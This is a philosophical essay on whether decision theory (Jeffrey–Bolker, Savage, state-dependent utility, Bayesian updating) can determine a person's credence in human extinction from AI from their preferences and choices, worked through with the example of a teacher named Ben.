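Suppose that on one interpretation Ben has a credence of 0.1 in extinction, which has a desirability of −9, and 0.9 in survival, which has a desirability of 1. The average desirability is 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0, as it should be. Suppose also that no proposition is worse than −9 or better than 1. On this interpretation, Ben has a credence of 0.5 that there will be an international treaty on AI, and his credence in extinction is 0.05 given the treaty and 0.15 without it. The treaty's desirability is then 0.05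 × (−9) + 0.95 × 1 = 0.5.

| | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in extinction | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Desirability of extinction | −9 | −90 | −1.64 |
| Desirability of survival | 1 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Credence in a treaty | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.375 |
| Desirability of a treaty | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Desirability of no treaty | −0.5 | −0.53 | −0.40 |

Ben has the same preferences on all three interpretations, including a preference for a treaty. But on one he is nearly sure that humanity will survive and regards extinction as an immense loss, while on another he expects extinction and minds it much less. In this example *c* can be anything between −1 and 1/9, so his credence in extinction can be anything strictly between 0 and 1.

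The example is extreme, because if all of Ben's desirabilities lie between −9 and 1, he cares only about whether humanity survives. Extinction averages −9 and nothing is worse than −9, so every way of going extinct must be equally bad. By the same reasoning, every way of surviving must be equally good. Most people think some futures are much better than others. Suppose the best possibility has a desirability of 3 and the worst −18, while extinction and survival still average −9 and 1. Then *c* has to lie between −1/3 and 1/18, and Ben's credence in extinction has to lie between 0.05 and 0.40. If the limits were 90 and −900, his credence would have to lie between about 0.099 and 0.11.

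Strangely, Ben's credence in extinction depends on how he ranks possibilities he may consider absurdly unlikely. Only their desirability affects the limits on *c*. The worst possibility limits how low his credence can go, and the best limits how high. If the best had a desirability of 3 and the worst −900, for instance, the range would still be about 0.099 to 0.40. A man who can imagine futures a hundred times worse than extinction, and others ninety times better than ordinary survival, therefore has a much more definite credence in extinction than a man who can imagine neither, even if they agree about everything that might realistically happen.

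If desirabilities have no limit in either direction, *c* must be 0 and the credences are unique. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* describes the same division geometrically, with preferences fitting either exactly one probability function or a family of them connected by transformations of this kind. It is hard to tell whether a person's desirabilities are unlimited. People with unlimited desirabilities can always name something better and something worse than any given proposition, but Broome notes that many people with limited desirabilities can too. Jeffrey found a condition that separates the two groups exactly, though Broome calls it "intuitively opaque".

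Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, doubt that people have unbounded preferences, and doubt even more that a creature must have them in order to have beliefs at all. They also mention that some decision theorists think unbounded preferences are irrational because of the St. Petersburg paradox, in which someone builds a gamble of infinite value out of ever better prizes. That argument has less force here because, as Broome points out, Jeffrey's theory doesn't let anyone assign chosen probabilities to prizes, but this doesn't address the doubt that people have unbounded preferences.

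Everyone's preferences fix some of their credences uniquely. The transformation doesn't change the credence of any proposition with a desirability of 0, so Ben's credence in two heads in two tosses is 25% on every interpretation. His preferences therefore fix his credences about coins, but not whether he thinks extinction is more likely than two heads.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson illustrate the same problem with a woman called Karla. They say that Jeffrey's theory can't settle whether she thinks it likelier that she has a successful career and it snows in London, or that she has a successful career and it snows in Copenhagen. The example is badly chosen, because if Karla cares about her career and not about where it snows, the two propositions are equally desirable. The transformation then multiplies both credences by the same factor, so their order can't change. Extinction is a better example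 because its desirability differs so much from that of the coins.

For Davidson, the choice between probability functions can also affect what a speaker's words mean. His interpreter applies charity to the sentences a speaker holds true, and presumably she holds a sentence true when her credence in it is high enough. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson show that two probability functions can fit the same preferences and yet put different sentences above the threshold. If the threshold is one half, Ben holds "AI will wipe out humanity" true when *c* is −0.5 but not when *c* is 0.1. The interpreter would then apply charity to different sentences, and might give Ben's words different meanings.

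### Degrees of belief that are not probabilities

Even preferences that fit exactly one probability function also fit other numbers, if the interpreter changes the rule for combining the numbers with utilities. Zynda (2000) drew attention to this in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, with an example in which the interpreter multiplies each credence by 9 and adds 1. Impossible propositions then get 1 and certain ones get 10. Ben's credence of 0.10 in extinction becomes a "degree of belief" of 1.9, and survival gets 9.1. These numbers break the laws of probability, because extinction and survival add up to 11, while the certain proposition that one or the other will happen gets 10.

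To value an act, the interpreter now multiplies each utility by its degree of belief, subtracts the utility from the product, and adds up the results. For Ben's overall prospects this gives (1.9 × (−9) + 9) + (9.1 × 1 − 1) = −8.1 + 8.1 = 0. The answer is always nine times the ordinary expected utility, so the ranking of acts never changes. Zynda concluded that a person whom we can represent as having probabilities doesn't necessarily have them. Singling out probabilities requires other considerations, such as simplicity. We can avoid this requirement by denying that the numbers describe something real or by holding that only qualitative comparisons are real.

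The numbers 1.9 and 0.10 might represent the same credence in different units. Elliott's 2026 paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes a test for this and draws a comparison with length. We usually represent lengths so that the number for two rods laid end to end is the sum of their numbers. We could instead write 10 to the power of each length in meters, and then the numbers would multiply. The rods would be the same, but we would have to rewrite physical laws to fit the new numbers. Similarly, we would have to change the ordinary formula for expected utility to use Zynda's numbers.

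Elliott counts two representations as equivalent if they have the same structure. One rule must convert each credence in the first representation into a credence in the second using only its value, and another rule must do the same for utilities. The converted credences and utilities must also yield the same preferences. Zynda's numbers meet these conditions, because 0.10 becomes 1.9 whatever the proposition is about. Numbers that multiply where probabilities add also meet them.

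If a person's utilities are state-dependent, meaning that the value of a prize depends on what else is the case, an interpreter can replace the person's credences with almost any others. For example, he can halve the credence in a state and double every utility in that state, which leaves their products unchanged. But a prize that had one utility then has several, depending on the state, so no rule converts the old utilities into the new ones. Elliott concludes that such an interpretation describes a different psychology that happens to produce the same preferences.

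Jeffrey's transformation fails the same test. On the first interpretation of Ben, he has a credence of 0.10 in extinction and also in a ten-sided die landing on 7, which he doesn't care about. With *c* at −0.5, his credence in extinction rises to 0.55, while his credence about the die stays at 0.10. No rule that depends only on the old credence could produce both results. So the interpretations on which Ben gives extinction 1% and 55% are real rivals, whereas Zynda's 1.9 is only an unusual way of writing 10%. A philosopher who thinks credences are only a device for summarizing preferences will disagree, and will count all these representations as descriptions of the same state.

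### Having credences and being representable as having them

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, make the more basic criticism that a theorem that lets us represent Ben as maximizing expected utility gives us no reason to think the numbers describe his state of mind. We could also represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it still wouldn't be a human teller.

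They imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain course of action would do it, yet he prefers the course that keeps her safe. A representation theorem would still assign him his old credences and utilities, because his preferences are the same.

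An interpretivist will deny that Holmes could lose his credences and keep all his preferences, because on this view credences are whatever best rationalizes preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson accept that such a theory of belief would close the gap. But Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theory is then an extra assumption that needs its own defense. If it is an empirical hypothesis, they think the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. In experiments, subjects reliably violate the conditions that the usual theorems impose on preferences. Emotions also interfere, as when people who know that cockroaches are harmless leave the room rather than brush one off a desk. If the theory is instead a definition of "credence", then people who violate the conditions have no credences in that sense, and the definition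 is no longer about what we wanted to know.

This argument is strong against anyone who derives credences directly from a theorem, but weaker against Lewis. His best interpretation only has to fit a person better than its rivals do, and it allows for ordinary irrationality. However, the uniqueness proofs apply only to preferences that meet their conditions exactly, so an interpreter who allows for mistakes in Ben's preferences has to consider interpretations that are not among the exact representations.

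### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson combine several of these difficulties into a trilemma. They argue that every existing theorem has at least one of three faults: it leaves a person's beliefs underdetermined, it imposes conditions that no real person meets, or it requires facts that an interpreter can't get from the physical truths.

An interpretivist who uses a theorem to explain what it is to have beliefs needs conditions on preferences that even confused and impulsive believers meet. Stricter conditions would imply that ordinary people have no beliefs. But weak conditions yield only the products of credences and utilities, as in Jeffrey's theory. To separate credences from utilities, a theorist can demand more of people's preferences, as the statistician Leonard Savage did when he required preferences about acts that have the same outcome whatever happens. Or the theorist can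 give the interpreter more information to start from.

Other decision theories do no better, according to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson. Lewis favored causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about, but its usual versions build on Jeffrey's theory or a similar one and have the same problem. Prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people really choose, fits behavior better. But an interpreter using it would infer "decision weights" from choices, and the choices don't determine which credences lie behind those weights. The theory also assumes that people simplify a decision before making it, and an interpreter can't observe how they have simplified it.

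### Bradley's conditionals

In 1998 Richard Bradley proposed adding conditionals to Jeffrey's theory. Someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. Such preferences contain some of the information in Ramsey's gambles, but the person only has to consider learning that the conditional is true, and nobody has to make the wine depend on the chicken.

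Suppose Ben is the man whose possibilities range from −18 to 3. Painless extinction has a desirability of −8, compared with −9 for extinction on average, and survival with a cure for cancer has 1.15, compared with 1 for survival on average. The interpreter asks whether he would rather learn that if humanity dies out it will be painless, or that if humanity survives there will be a cure. Under Ramsey's rule for conditional prospects, the first is worth 0.1 × (−8) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 and the second is worth 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 1.15 = 0.135, so Ben would rather hear about the cure. Now let *c* be 0.05, which lowers his credence in extinction to 5.5% and makes extinction worse. The two values become about 0.167 and 0.128, so he would rather hear about the painless end. This preference therefore distinguishes two interpretations that no preference in Jeffrey's original theory could tell apart.

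Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that no choice could reveal a preference between conditionals. They say we can let someone choose between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but not between "if chicken, then white wine" and "if beef, then beer". This seems too strong for the dinner case. A guest who doesn't yet know what the cook is making could tell the waiter which drink to bring with which dish, and a choice between such instructions would be some evidence of a preference between conditionals. The objection does hold for extinction, since nobody can instruct anyone to make extinction painless if it happens.

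Davidson's interpreter could present the sentences and observe which one Ben prefers to be true, but doesn't yet know which of Ben's words means "if". The test for "not both" finds only words that make the truth of a compound sentence depend only on the truth of its parts, and Bradley's "if" isn't one of them. An interpreter who assumed that it was would again be left with Jeffrey's range of credences. The principle of charity might help identify the word later, but the interpreter has to apply it to sentences that Ben holds true, and wanted the conditionals to find those sentences.

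### Joyce's comparative beliefs

James Joyce's repair, which Jeffrey had already mentioned in passing, is to add a second relation to preference, that of being more confident of one proposition than of another. If both relations meet the right conditions and fit together, exactly one probability function represents the person's credences.

Suppose Ben's preferences leave his credence in extinction anywhere between 5% and 40%. Comparisons with tosses of a fair coin can narrow that range. If he is more confident of extinction than of four heads in four tosses, but less confident of it than of two heads in two tosses, his credence must be between 6.25% and 25%. Enough comparisons of this sort would leave only one possible credence.

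*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, a 2026 revision of another paper on Elliott's website, also takes both preference and comparative confidence as basic, but it assumes less about comparative confidence and relies more on preferences. Someone who is more confident of survival than of extinction could have any credence in extinction below one half. But if this person is also indifferent between getting one unit of utility if humanity survives and three units if it doesn't, their credence in survival must be three times their credence in extinction, which makes their credence in extinction 25%. The theorem is meant to explain why ratios of credences are meaningful, so its conditions need not hold for real people or even for all rational people. It also presupposes that confidence can't be reduced to preference, so it offers little to someone who wants to reduce it.

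Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make that complaint about Joyce's proposal. An interpreter who knows Ben's preferences can infer only that if Ben has comparative beliefs of the right kind, one of the remaining probability functions represents them. The interpreter can't tell from the preferences whether Ben has such beliefs or which function is right. Joyce wouldn't mind, because he never meant to reduce belief to preference. But for an interpretivist, accepting the second relation as basic amounts to giving up on explaining belief.

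An interpretivist could instead use the principle of charity to supply the missing comparisons. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's complaint of circularity applies here too, since Ben's preferences don't reveal how he understands his evidence or what he believed before he had any. But in Jeffrey's theory the interpreter lacks only one number, *c*, which is the same for all of Ben's beliefs, so one reliable credence about something Ben cares about would determine it.

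Suppose Ben has seen mortality tables that give people like him a 0.2% chance of dying this year. Suppose also that he would find his own death, with a desirability of −8, almost as bad as human extinction. The interpretations on which his credence in extinction approaches 5% and 40% would then put his credence in dying this year at about 0.11% and 0.73%. An interpreter applying the principle of charity could reject both and choose the interpretation that gives him 0.2%, on which his credence in extinction is 10%. If Ben were so unselfish that his own death had a desirability of only −0.01, both extreme interpretations would put his credence in dying this year at about 0.2%, so the tables would not help the interpreter choose.

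## Which choices depend on a credence in extinction

Ben's actual choices provide much less evidence than his complete preferences would, and he would make most of those choices the same way at any credence in extinction short of certainty. The main exceptions are choices between having something now and something later, and choices that change the risk itself.

### Why most choices reveal nothing

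Suppose Ben is deciding whether to spend next summer in Italy or at the lake, and has a credence *p* that humanity will die out before then. Let *D*(extinction) be how much better Italy would be for him than the lake if that happens, and *D*(survival) how much better it would be if it doesn't. Where he goes has no effect on the risk, so

expected utility of Italy − expected utility of the lake = *p* × *D*(extinction) + (1 − *p*) × *D*(survival).

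If extinction comes before the holiday, he has no holiday either way, so *D*(extinction) is 0. The expected difference is then (1 − *p*)*D*(survival), which has the same sign as *D*(survival) for every *p* below 1. If *D*(survival) is 4, Italy is ahead by 3.96 at a credence of 1% and by 2 at a credence of 50%, and he books Italy in both cases.

Ben's credence is also irrelevant to his choice between tea and coffee this morning, but for a different reason. He will have finished the cup before any catastrophe, so the two *D*s are equal and *p* cancels.

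If a choice doesn't affect the risk of extinction, Ben's credence in extinction matters only when one option is better if extinction comes and the other is better if it doesn't. This is because the expected difference in value between the options is a weighted average of the differences in those two cases, and changing the weights can change its sign only if one difference is positive and the other negative. Buying fire insurance is a choice of this kind, since it is better to have it if there is a fire and better not to have bought it if there isn't, but hardly any of Ben's choices depend on extinction in this way. He might warn his pupils about AI because he would be glad he had if extinction came and would feel foolish if it didn't, but an interpreter would then need to know how strong each feeling would be to infer his credence.

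### Savage's theorem and the meteorite

An interpreter could instead try to offer Ben a proper bet on extinction. Leonard Savage built a theory of belief on such bets in 1954. In his theory, states are the ways things might turn out, and consequences are what the person might end up with. An act assigns a consequence to every state, and the person can't influence which state is actual. To find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, the theorist offers a bet on each with the same prize and sees which one the person takes.

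Savage's postulates make this test reliable. One of them, the sure-thing principle, generalizes the point about Ben's holiday. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, their ranking can't depend on what that consequence is. Other postulates require the person to rank consequences the same way in every state that matters to their choices, and to prefer betting on the same event whatever the prize. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) sets out the theorem that preferences satisfying all the postulates maximize expected utility for exactly one probability function and one utility function, whose zero and unit are arbitrary. That would give Ben a single credence in extinction, whereas the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem usually leaves a range.

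To get this result, Savage had to assume that a person has preferences among all possible assignments of consequences to states. These include constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state. The theorist can use them to compare consequences without uncertainty about which one the person will get.

*Radical interpretation and decision theory* describes a case in which constant acts are impossible. Karla thinks there is some chance that a meteorite will soon kill everyone. Savage's theory then requires an act that delivers the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity lives on for another 200,000 years. No physically possible act would do this, and Karla couldn't sensibly believe that one would. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu proved in 2018 that two constant acts of unequal value are enough for a theorem like Savage's, but in this case not even one is possible. Davidson's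 interpreter could still show Karla a sentence describing a constant act, but she may have no preference about whether it is true.

An interpreter who only wants Karla's credence in rain can leave the meteorite off the list of states, but then learns nothing about her credence in extinction. A more promising reply is to describe consequences narrowly, so that $100 in a safe for Karla is the same consequence whether or not the meteorite strikes. But for Savage a consequence has to include everything the person cares about, and when Karla wants $100, she doesn't want it in a world with nobody in it. If we still call it the same consequence, its utility must be state-dependent.

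### Prizes that are worth less in some states

The economist Robert Aumann raised the difficulty with Savage in 1971, in correspondence that includes the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). His example was a man whose wife is gravely ill. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025), Savage replied that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until something better turned up.

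In Baccelli's version of the example, Mrs. Smith needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and Mr. Smith, himself a surgeon, thinks the two outcomes equally likely. A decision theorist tries to discover this by letting him bet money on them. If he would enjoy every dollar half as much without his wife, a dollar paid if she dies counts half as much in his decisions as a dollar paid if she lives, so he bets as though he gave her a two-thirds chance of surviving. If no amount of money would matter to him without her, he is indifferent between any two payments he would receive if she dies, and Savage's theorem assigns her death a probability of 0.

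Mr. Smith satisfies all of Savage's postulates in both versions. The postulates guarantee that we can represent him with utilities that are the same in every state, but not that this representation is the right one. Baccelli concludes that the only safe inference from such bets is that a person gives an event some probability above 0 if they ever care which prize they would get should it happen.

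A theorist can't draw even that inference about extinction. Everyone is in the position of the devastated husband, because a prize is worth nothing to someone who is dead. A theorist who followed Savage's method would conclude that Anna, Ben and the most pessimistic AI researcher all have a credence of 0 in extinction.

Paying people for accurate forecasts has the same problem. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster loses money in proportion to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Tsakas shows that the most profitable odds to report are the forecaster's real odds multiplied by the relative value of money in the two states. If money is worthless after extinction, the most profitable report is 0%, whatever the forecaster believes.

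### The reweighting identity

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, states the general problem in one line. For any state *s* and any positive number *k*,

*P*(*s*) × *u*(*s*) = (*k* × *P*(*s*)) × (*u*(*s*) / *k*).

Halving a credence and doubling the utilities that go with it is the case where *k* is one half. Each state can have its own factor, and expected utilities stay the same provided the new probabilities add up to 1. But in Jeffrey's transformation, all the changes depend on the single number *c*.

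Suppose one interpretation gives Ben a credence of 1% in extinction. An interpreter can raise this to 50% and compensate by dividing the utility of every outcome involving extinction by 50. Ben's credence in survival falls from 99% to 50%, so the interpreter multiplies the utility of every outcome involving survival by 1.98. Ben still ranks all acts that don't affect the risk of extinction in the same order. The interpreter could have reached a credence of 0.001% or 99% in the same way.

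The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that even the choice of currency can make this difference. In Baccelli's adaptation of their example, a dollar will be worth either one euro or half a euro next month, and a trader who values each extra dollar equally is indifferent between winning $100 in the first case and winning $100 in the second. If we treat dollars as the constant prize, her credence in each case is one half. But €100 is worth $100 in the first case and $200 in the second, so if we treat euros as the constant prize, she appears from the same choices to think the second case twice as likely as the first.

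New evidence doesn't distinguish the two interpretations. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, point out that if we update two such representations on the same news, they still yield the same preferences. News of a laboratory accident that raised Ben's credence from 1% to 5% on one interpretation would raise it from 50% to 84% on the other, and both would still imply the same choices among acts that don't affect the risk. So the 50% interpretation needn't make his dread of extinction depend on what he has read. It seemed to earlier only because the example kept each act's total expected utility fixed, whereas his choices depend only on how the acts compare.

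The same economists suggest choosing, by convention, the probability function on which an extra dollar has the same value in every state at the person's present wealth. This preserves some standard results about when people buy risky assets, but the economists grant that the chosen probabilities need not represent the person's beliefs. The convention can't be applied to extinction, because an extra dollar has no value in that state.

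### Attempts to separate credence from utility

Economists have looked for further evidence to distinguish between the reweighted interpretations. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, add preferences between combinations of a prize and a state. For example, a football fan compares watching a game in the stadium in the rain with watching it at home while the sun shines. From such preferences, the theorist can infer how much each prize is worth to the fan in each state, and can then infer the fan's credence in rain from the decision to go to the stadium or stay at home. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to think of a real situation in which someone would face these extra comparisons. Their method also requires the person to prefer some prize to another within every state, and extinction doesn't meet this condition.

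Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, ask instead what the person would prefer given a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and require the person's actual preferences to be consistent with the answers. But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) reports that the theorist has to pick this distribution arbitrarily, and that the method therefore doesn't guarantee a unique credence.

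Tsakas's own solution uses a second question whose answer the person doesn't care about once the first is settled. Suppose a woman's husband is paralyzed and enters a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting an experimental drug and otherwise gets a placebo. She cares enormously whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she doesn't care which pill he took. We can therefore use bets that pay only if he recovers to measure how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and bets that pay only if he doesn't to measure how likely she thinks it is if he doesn't. If these probabilities are 80% and 40%, they average to the known 50% only if she gives recovery a probability of 25%, since 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. She must then give him a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is the chance she gave him before anyone mentioned the drug.

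This is ingenious and needs only two numbers. For extinction, the second question might be which of two companies built the fatal system. But half of the bets would then have to pay out only if humanity is extinct.

The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze inferred credences using acts and information that change the probabilities. In his example, a sailor about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores may run into a storm, which could do minor damage or bring down the mast. Taking on a volunteer crew makes the second outcome less likely relative to the first. Suppose that swapping one bet for another would be worth as much to the sailor with the crew as without it. The swap must then bring the same gain in utility whether the damage is minor or the mast comes down, because otherwise its value would depend on how likely each is. The theorist can use that gain as a common unit of utility for both states.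 A weather forecast with known probabilities provides a common unit for storm and no storm in the same way, and the theorist can then infer the sailor's credences from his ordinary bets. For extinction, the theorist would need a bet that brings Ben the same gain whether or not humanity survives, and others that bring him a gain only if it doesn't.

Dropping the assumption that people maximize expected utility helps in some cases. Suppose a person has a set of probability functions and judges each act by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. The person then uses different probabilities for different acts, and Baccelli proves that choices can sometimes rule out every reweighted alternative. But the proof assumes that what the person gets matters to them in every state, and Baccelli says that such solutions make little progress when there are states where it doesn't matter.

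### Trading the present for the future

If Ben has a pleasure today, he will have had it whether or not a catastrophe follows, so it is close to a prize he would receive in either case. A pleasure promised for next year is worth something to him only if he is alive to enjoy it. Taking today's pleasure is better if a catastrophe comes within the year, and waiting may be better if it doesn't, so his choice can depend on his credence in a catastrophe.

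Suppose Ben would give up at most 0.95 units today to have one unit next year. Two things could lower the value of the later unit. One is his discount factor, the value today of a unit next year to someone certain of being there to use it. The other is the hazard, his credence that catastrophe will happen within the year. His choice reveals only that

discount factor × (1 − hazard) = 0.95.

| Hazard per year | Discount factor | Credence in catastrophe within 25 years |
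|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0% |
| 3% | 0.979 | 53% |
| 5% | 1 | 72% |

The last column assumes that the hazard is the same every year. At 3%, for instance, the chance of surviving 25 years is 0.97 to the 25th power, or about 47%. A somewhat impatient man who is sure that humanity will survive therefore saves exactly as much as a perfectly patient man who thinks humanity will probably be gone within 25 years.

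The three savers in the table also make the same decisions about a pension, because each values a unit in 25 years at about 0.28 units today. A hazard concentrated in the 2030s would make Ben discount those years more steeply than others, but so would impatience that varied over time. If discount factors above 1 are unreasonable, the figure of 0.95 does limit his hazard to at most 5%.

How much Ben dreads extinction doesn't affect how much he saves, because his saving doesn't change the probability of extinction. If none of the available acts changes a state's probability, adding the same amount to the utility of every outcome in that state, or subtracting it, never changes the choice between them. Two people with the same hazards and discount factors will therefore save the same amount, even if one regards extinction as the worst thing imaginable and the other doesn't mind it.

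Saving also reflects a person's credence only in catastrophes that would make the savings useless. If AI took permanent control of the world but left people comfortable, Ben could still spend his pension, so an interpreter could learn nothing from his saving about that part of his credence in AI catastrophe. The 0.95 also includes his chance of dying from some other cause, which the interpreter would have to estimate and remove.

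### Paying to lower the risk

In their survey of the field, Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, contrast the demand for life insurance with the demand for safety. The buyer of a life insurance policy places a bet on their own death, while the buyer of a smoke alarm makes it less likely. Few people can do much about extinction, but they can give money to research on AI safety, campaign for regulation or change careers. If such an act removes some fraction of the risk, its expected benefit is

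fraction removed × credence in extinction × loss from extinction.

Suppose Ben could spend a weekend campaigning, which he believes would reduce the risk of extinction by a millionth of its current level, but he stays at home. If we measure the loss from extinction in weekends, his credence multiplied by that loss must be below a million. His choice is consistent with a credence of 50% if he puts the loss below 2 million weekends, and with a credence of 0.1% if he puts it below 1 billion.

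An eighty-year life contains about 4,200 weekends, so these limits correspond to roughly 480 and 240,000 lifetimes. Both are tiny compared with eight billion lives. But many decent people care far more about their family and friends than about strangers, so it would be rash to conclude that Ben's credence is low merely because the lower limit seems callous.

Spending a great deal on safety doesn't establish a high credence either. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate what a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would pay to avoid extinction by AI, and find that even a low probability justifies substantial spending. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may even prefer not to develop AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. That preference can reverse if utility rises without limit as wealth grows, so two planners with the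 same credence in extinction could make opposite decisions about building such a system.

The calculation for Ben's weekend also depends on what he thinks campaigning does. If he thinks it lowers the probability by a fixed amount, such as one in ten million, the expected benefit is that amount multiplied by the loss. An interpreter can then infer from his staying at home that he puts the loss below 10 million weekends, but not whether his credence is 1% or 50%. If he thinks campaigning achieves nothing, the interpreter can infer neither his credence nor the loss. In principle, an interpreter could find the loss from acts that lower the risk by a known amount, and then the credence from acts that lower it by a known fraction. But Ben's opinion of how much an act would lower the risk is a difference between two of his credences in extinction, so the interpreter would already have to know something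 about those credences.

Ben's saving and campaigning together don't fix his credence in extinction. Suppose he values a unit next year at 0.95 units today, and is exactly indifferent about giving up the weekend to remove a millionth of the risk over the next 25 years. He could have a yearly hazard of 5%, a discount factor of 1 and a loss of about 1.4 million weekends. He could also have a hazard of 3%, a discount factor of 0.979 and a loss of about 1.9 million weekends, or a hazard of 0.004%, a discount factor just above 0.95 and a loss of 1 billion weekends. His credence in extinction within 25 years would be 72% in the first case and 0.1% in the last.

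## Hypothetical choices and responses to new evidence

Ben's saving and campaigning were consistent with credences in extinction from 0.1% to 72%. But an interpreter may also use what Ben would do in situations that never arise, and many of those choices depend heavily on how likely he thinks catastrophe is. This is the strongest reply to the objection that too little behavior bears on extinction. Lewis's notion of fit supports it, because fit covers what a person would do after every possible body of evidence.

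Fit also covers what a person would be disposed to do after a different history of experience, which Lewis includes in a 1980 passage that Elliott quotes. So an interpreter may ask how Ben would react to news tomorrow, and also how he would be living now if he had heard different things at twenty. Suppose one alarming lecture at university would have led him to a job in AI safety. The interpreter must then give the young Ben credences that the lecture would have raised far enough for him to take that job, and Ben's current credences must follow from those same early credences and the evidence he did receive.

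### A change of career

Suppose Ben would leave teaching to work on AI safety if his credence in AI catastrophe reached 20%. Suppose also that he would resign after reading a report ten times more likely to appear if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, but would stay if the report were only three times more likely.

Bayes' rule converts these reactions into a range for his present credence. The odds of a proposition are its credence divided by the credence in its negation, so a credence of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is

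odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the report is if catastrophe is coming. Since the stronger report would bring Ben's odds to at least 1/4, they must now be at least 1/40, which is a credence of 1/41, or about 2.4%. The weaker report would leave them below 1/4, so they must now be below 1/12, which is a credence of 1/13, or about 7.7%.

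Considering more hypothetical reports would narrow the range. If he would resign after a report with a ratio of 7 but not after one with a ratio of 5, his credence is between about 3.4% and 4.8%. Anna might have the same 20% threshold but resign only if the report were thirty times more likely given a coming catastrophe than otherwise, and not if it were only twenty times more likely. Her credence would then be between 0.8% and 1.2%. The two teachers could live exactly alike and still differ in how they would respond to new evidence, which an interpretivist may take into account.

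### The threshold and the strength of the evidence

Ben's friends, who put his credence at 50%, don't have to give up yet. With a threshold of 20% and a credence of 50% he would already have resigned, but they can say that his threshold is 90%. It depends on how much he would dislike leaving his pupils, how much good he thinks he could do elsewhere and how bad he thinks catastrophe would be. The same two reactions fit any of these thresholds:

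| Credence at which Ben would resign | Present credence if the ratios are 10 and 3 | Present credence if the ratios are 20 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% to 0.7% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| 20% | 2.4% to 7.7% | 1.2% to 4% |
| 50% | 9% to 25% | 5% to 14% |
| 90% | 47% to 75% | 31% to 60% |

His reactions therefore show how much evidence it would take to make him resign, but not what his present odds are. As with the news of a laboratory accident, multiplying his present odds and his threshold odds by the same number changes none of his responses.

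The table's last column shows a further problem, which is that a likelihood ratio depends on two more of Ben's credences: how probable he thinks the report is if catastrophe is coming, and how probable he thinks it is otherwise. The physical facts determine which words he would read, but not how strongly he would take them as evidence of catastrophe. If he thinks AI laboratories publish alarming reports whatever the danger, the ratio is close to 1. The interpreter would therefore need some of Ben's unknown credences to find another, which is the circularity Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object to in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*.

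The best reply appeals to the principle of charity. People who disagree about how likely something is can often agree about how strongly a piece of evidence supports it, especially if the evidence comes from a source with a track record. Suppose the report comes from inspectors who raised the alarm at 80% of the chemical plants that later had serious accidents and at 8% of those that didn't. Their warnings about chemical plants have a likelihood ratio of 10, and if Ben knows this record, a charitable interpreter will ascribe roughly that ratio to him. But the inspectors have no record on human extinction. Ben has to judge how far their record on chemical plants applies to AI, and ratios of 3 and 20 might both be reasonable. Charity limits the ratios an interpreter can ascribe to him, but even exact ratios would not determine his threshold.

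### Can further hypothetical choices separate them?

One pair of hypothetical choices seems to reveal Ben's credence even if the interpreter doesn't know how bad Ben thinks extinction is or how strong any particular report would be. Suppose Ben would now give up at most one weekend to campaign for regulation. If he became certain that catastrophe was coming, apart from the tiny chance that campaigning would prevent it, he would give up at most 25 weekends. If the loss from extinction and the fraction of the risk he thinks he can remove stay the same, the expected benefit of campaigning is proportional to his credence in extinction, so his present credence is 1/25, or 4%. If it were 1%, he would give up as many as 100 weekends once he was certain, and if it were 50%, only two.

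The calculation assumes that 25 weekends matter 25 times as much to Ben as one. The interpreter can check this with coin tosses, as in Ramsey's method.

Someone who still thinks Ben's credence is 50% can explain in two ways why he would give up 25 weekends instead of two. One is that Ben might mind losing a weekend only a twenty-fourth as much if humanity later dies out as he would if it survives. This explanation reweights credences and utilities again, and it fits both of his choices exactly. But the attitude would be strange, because a weekend at the lake this June will be over long before 2095. Even someone who thinks life would have less point without future generations would hardly discount the weekend so steeply, so the principle of humanity counts against this interpretation.

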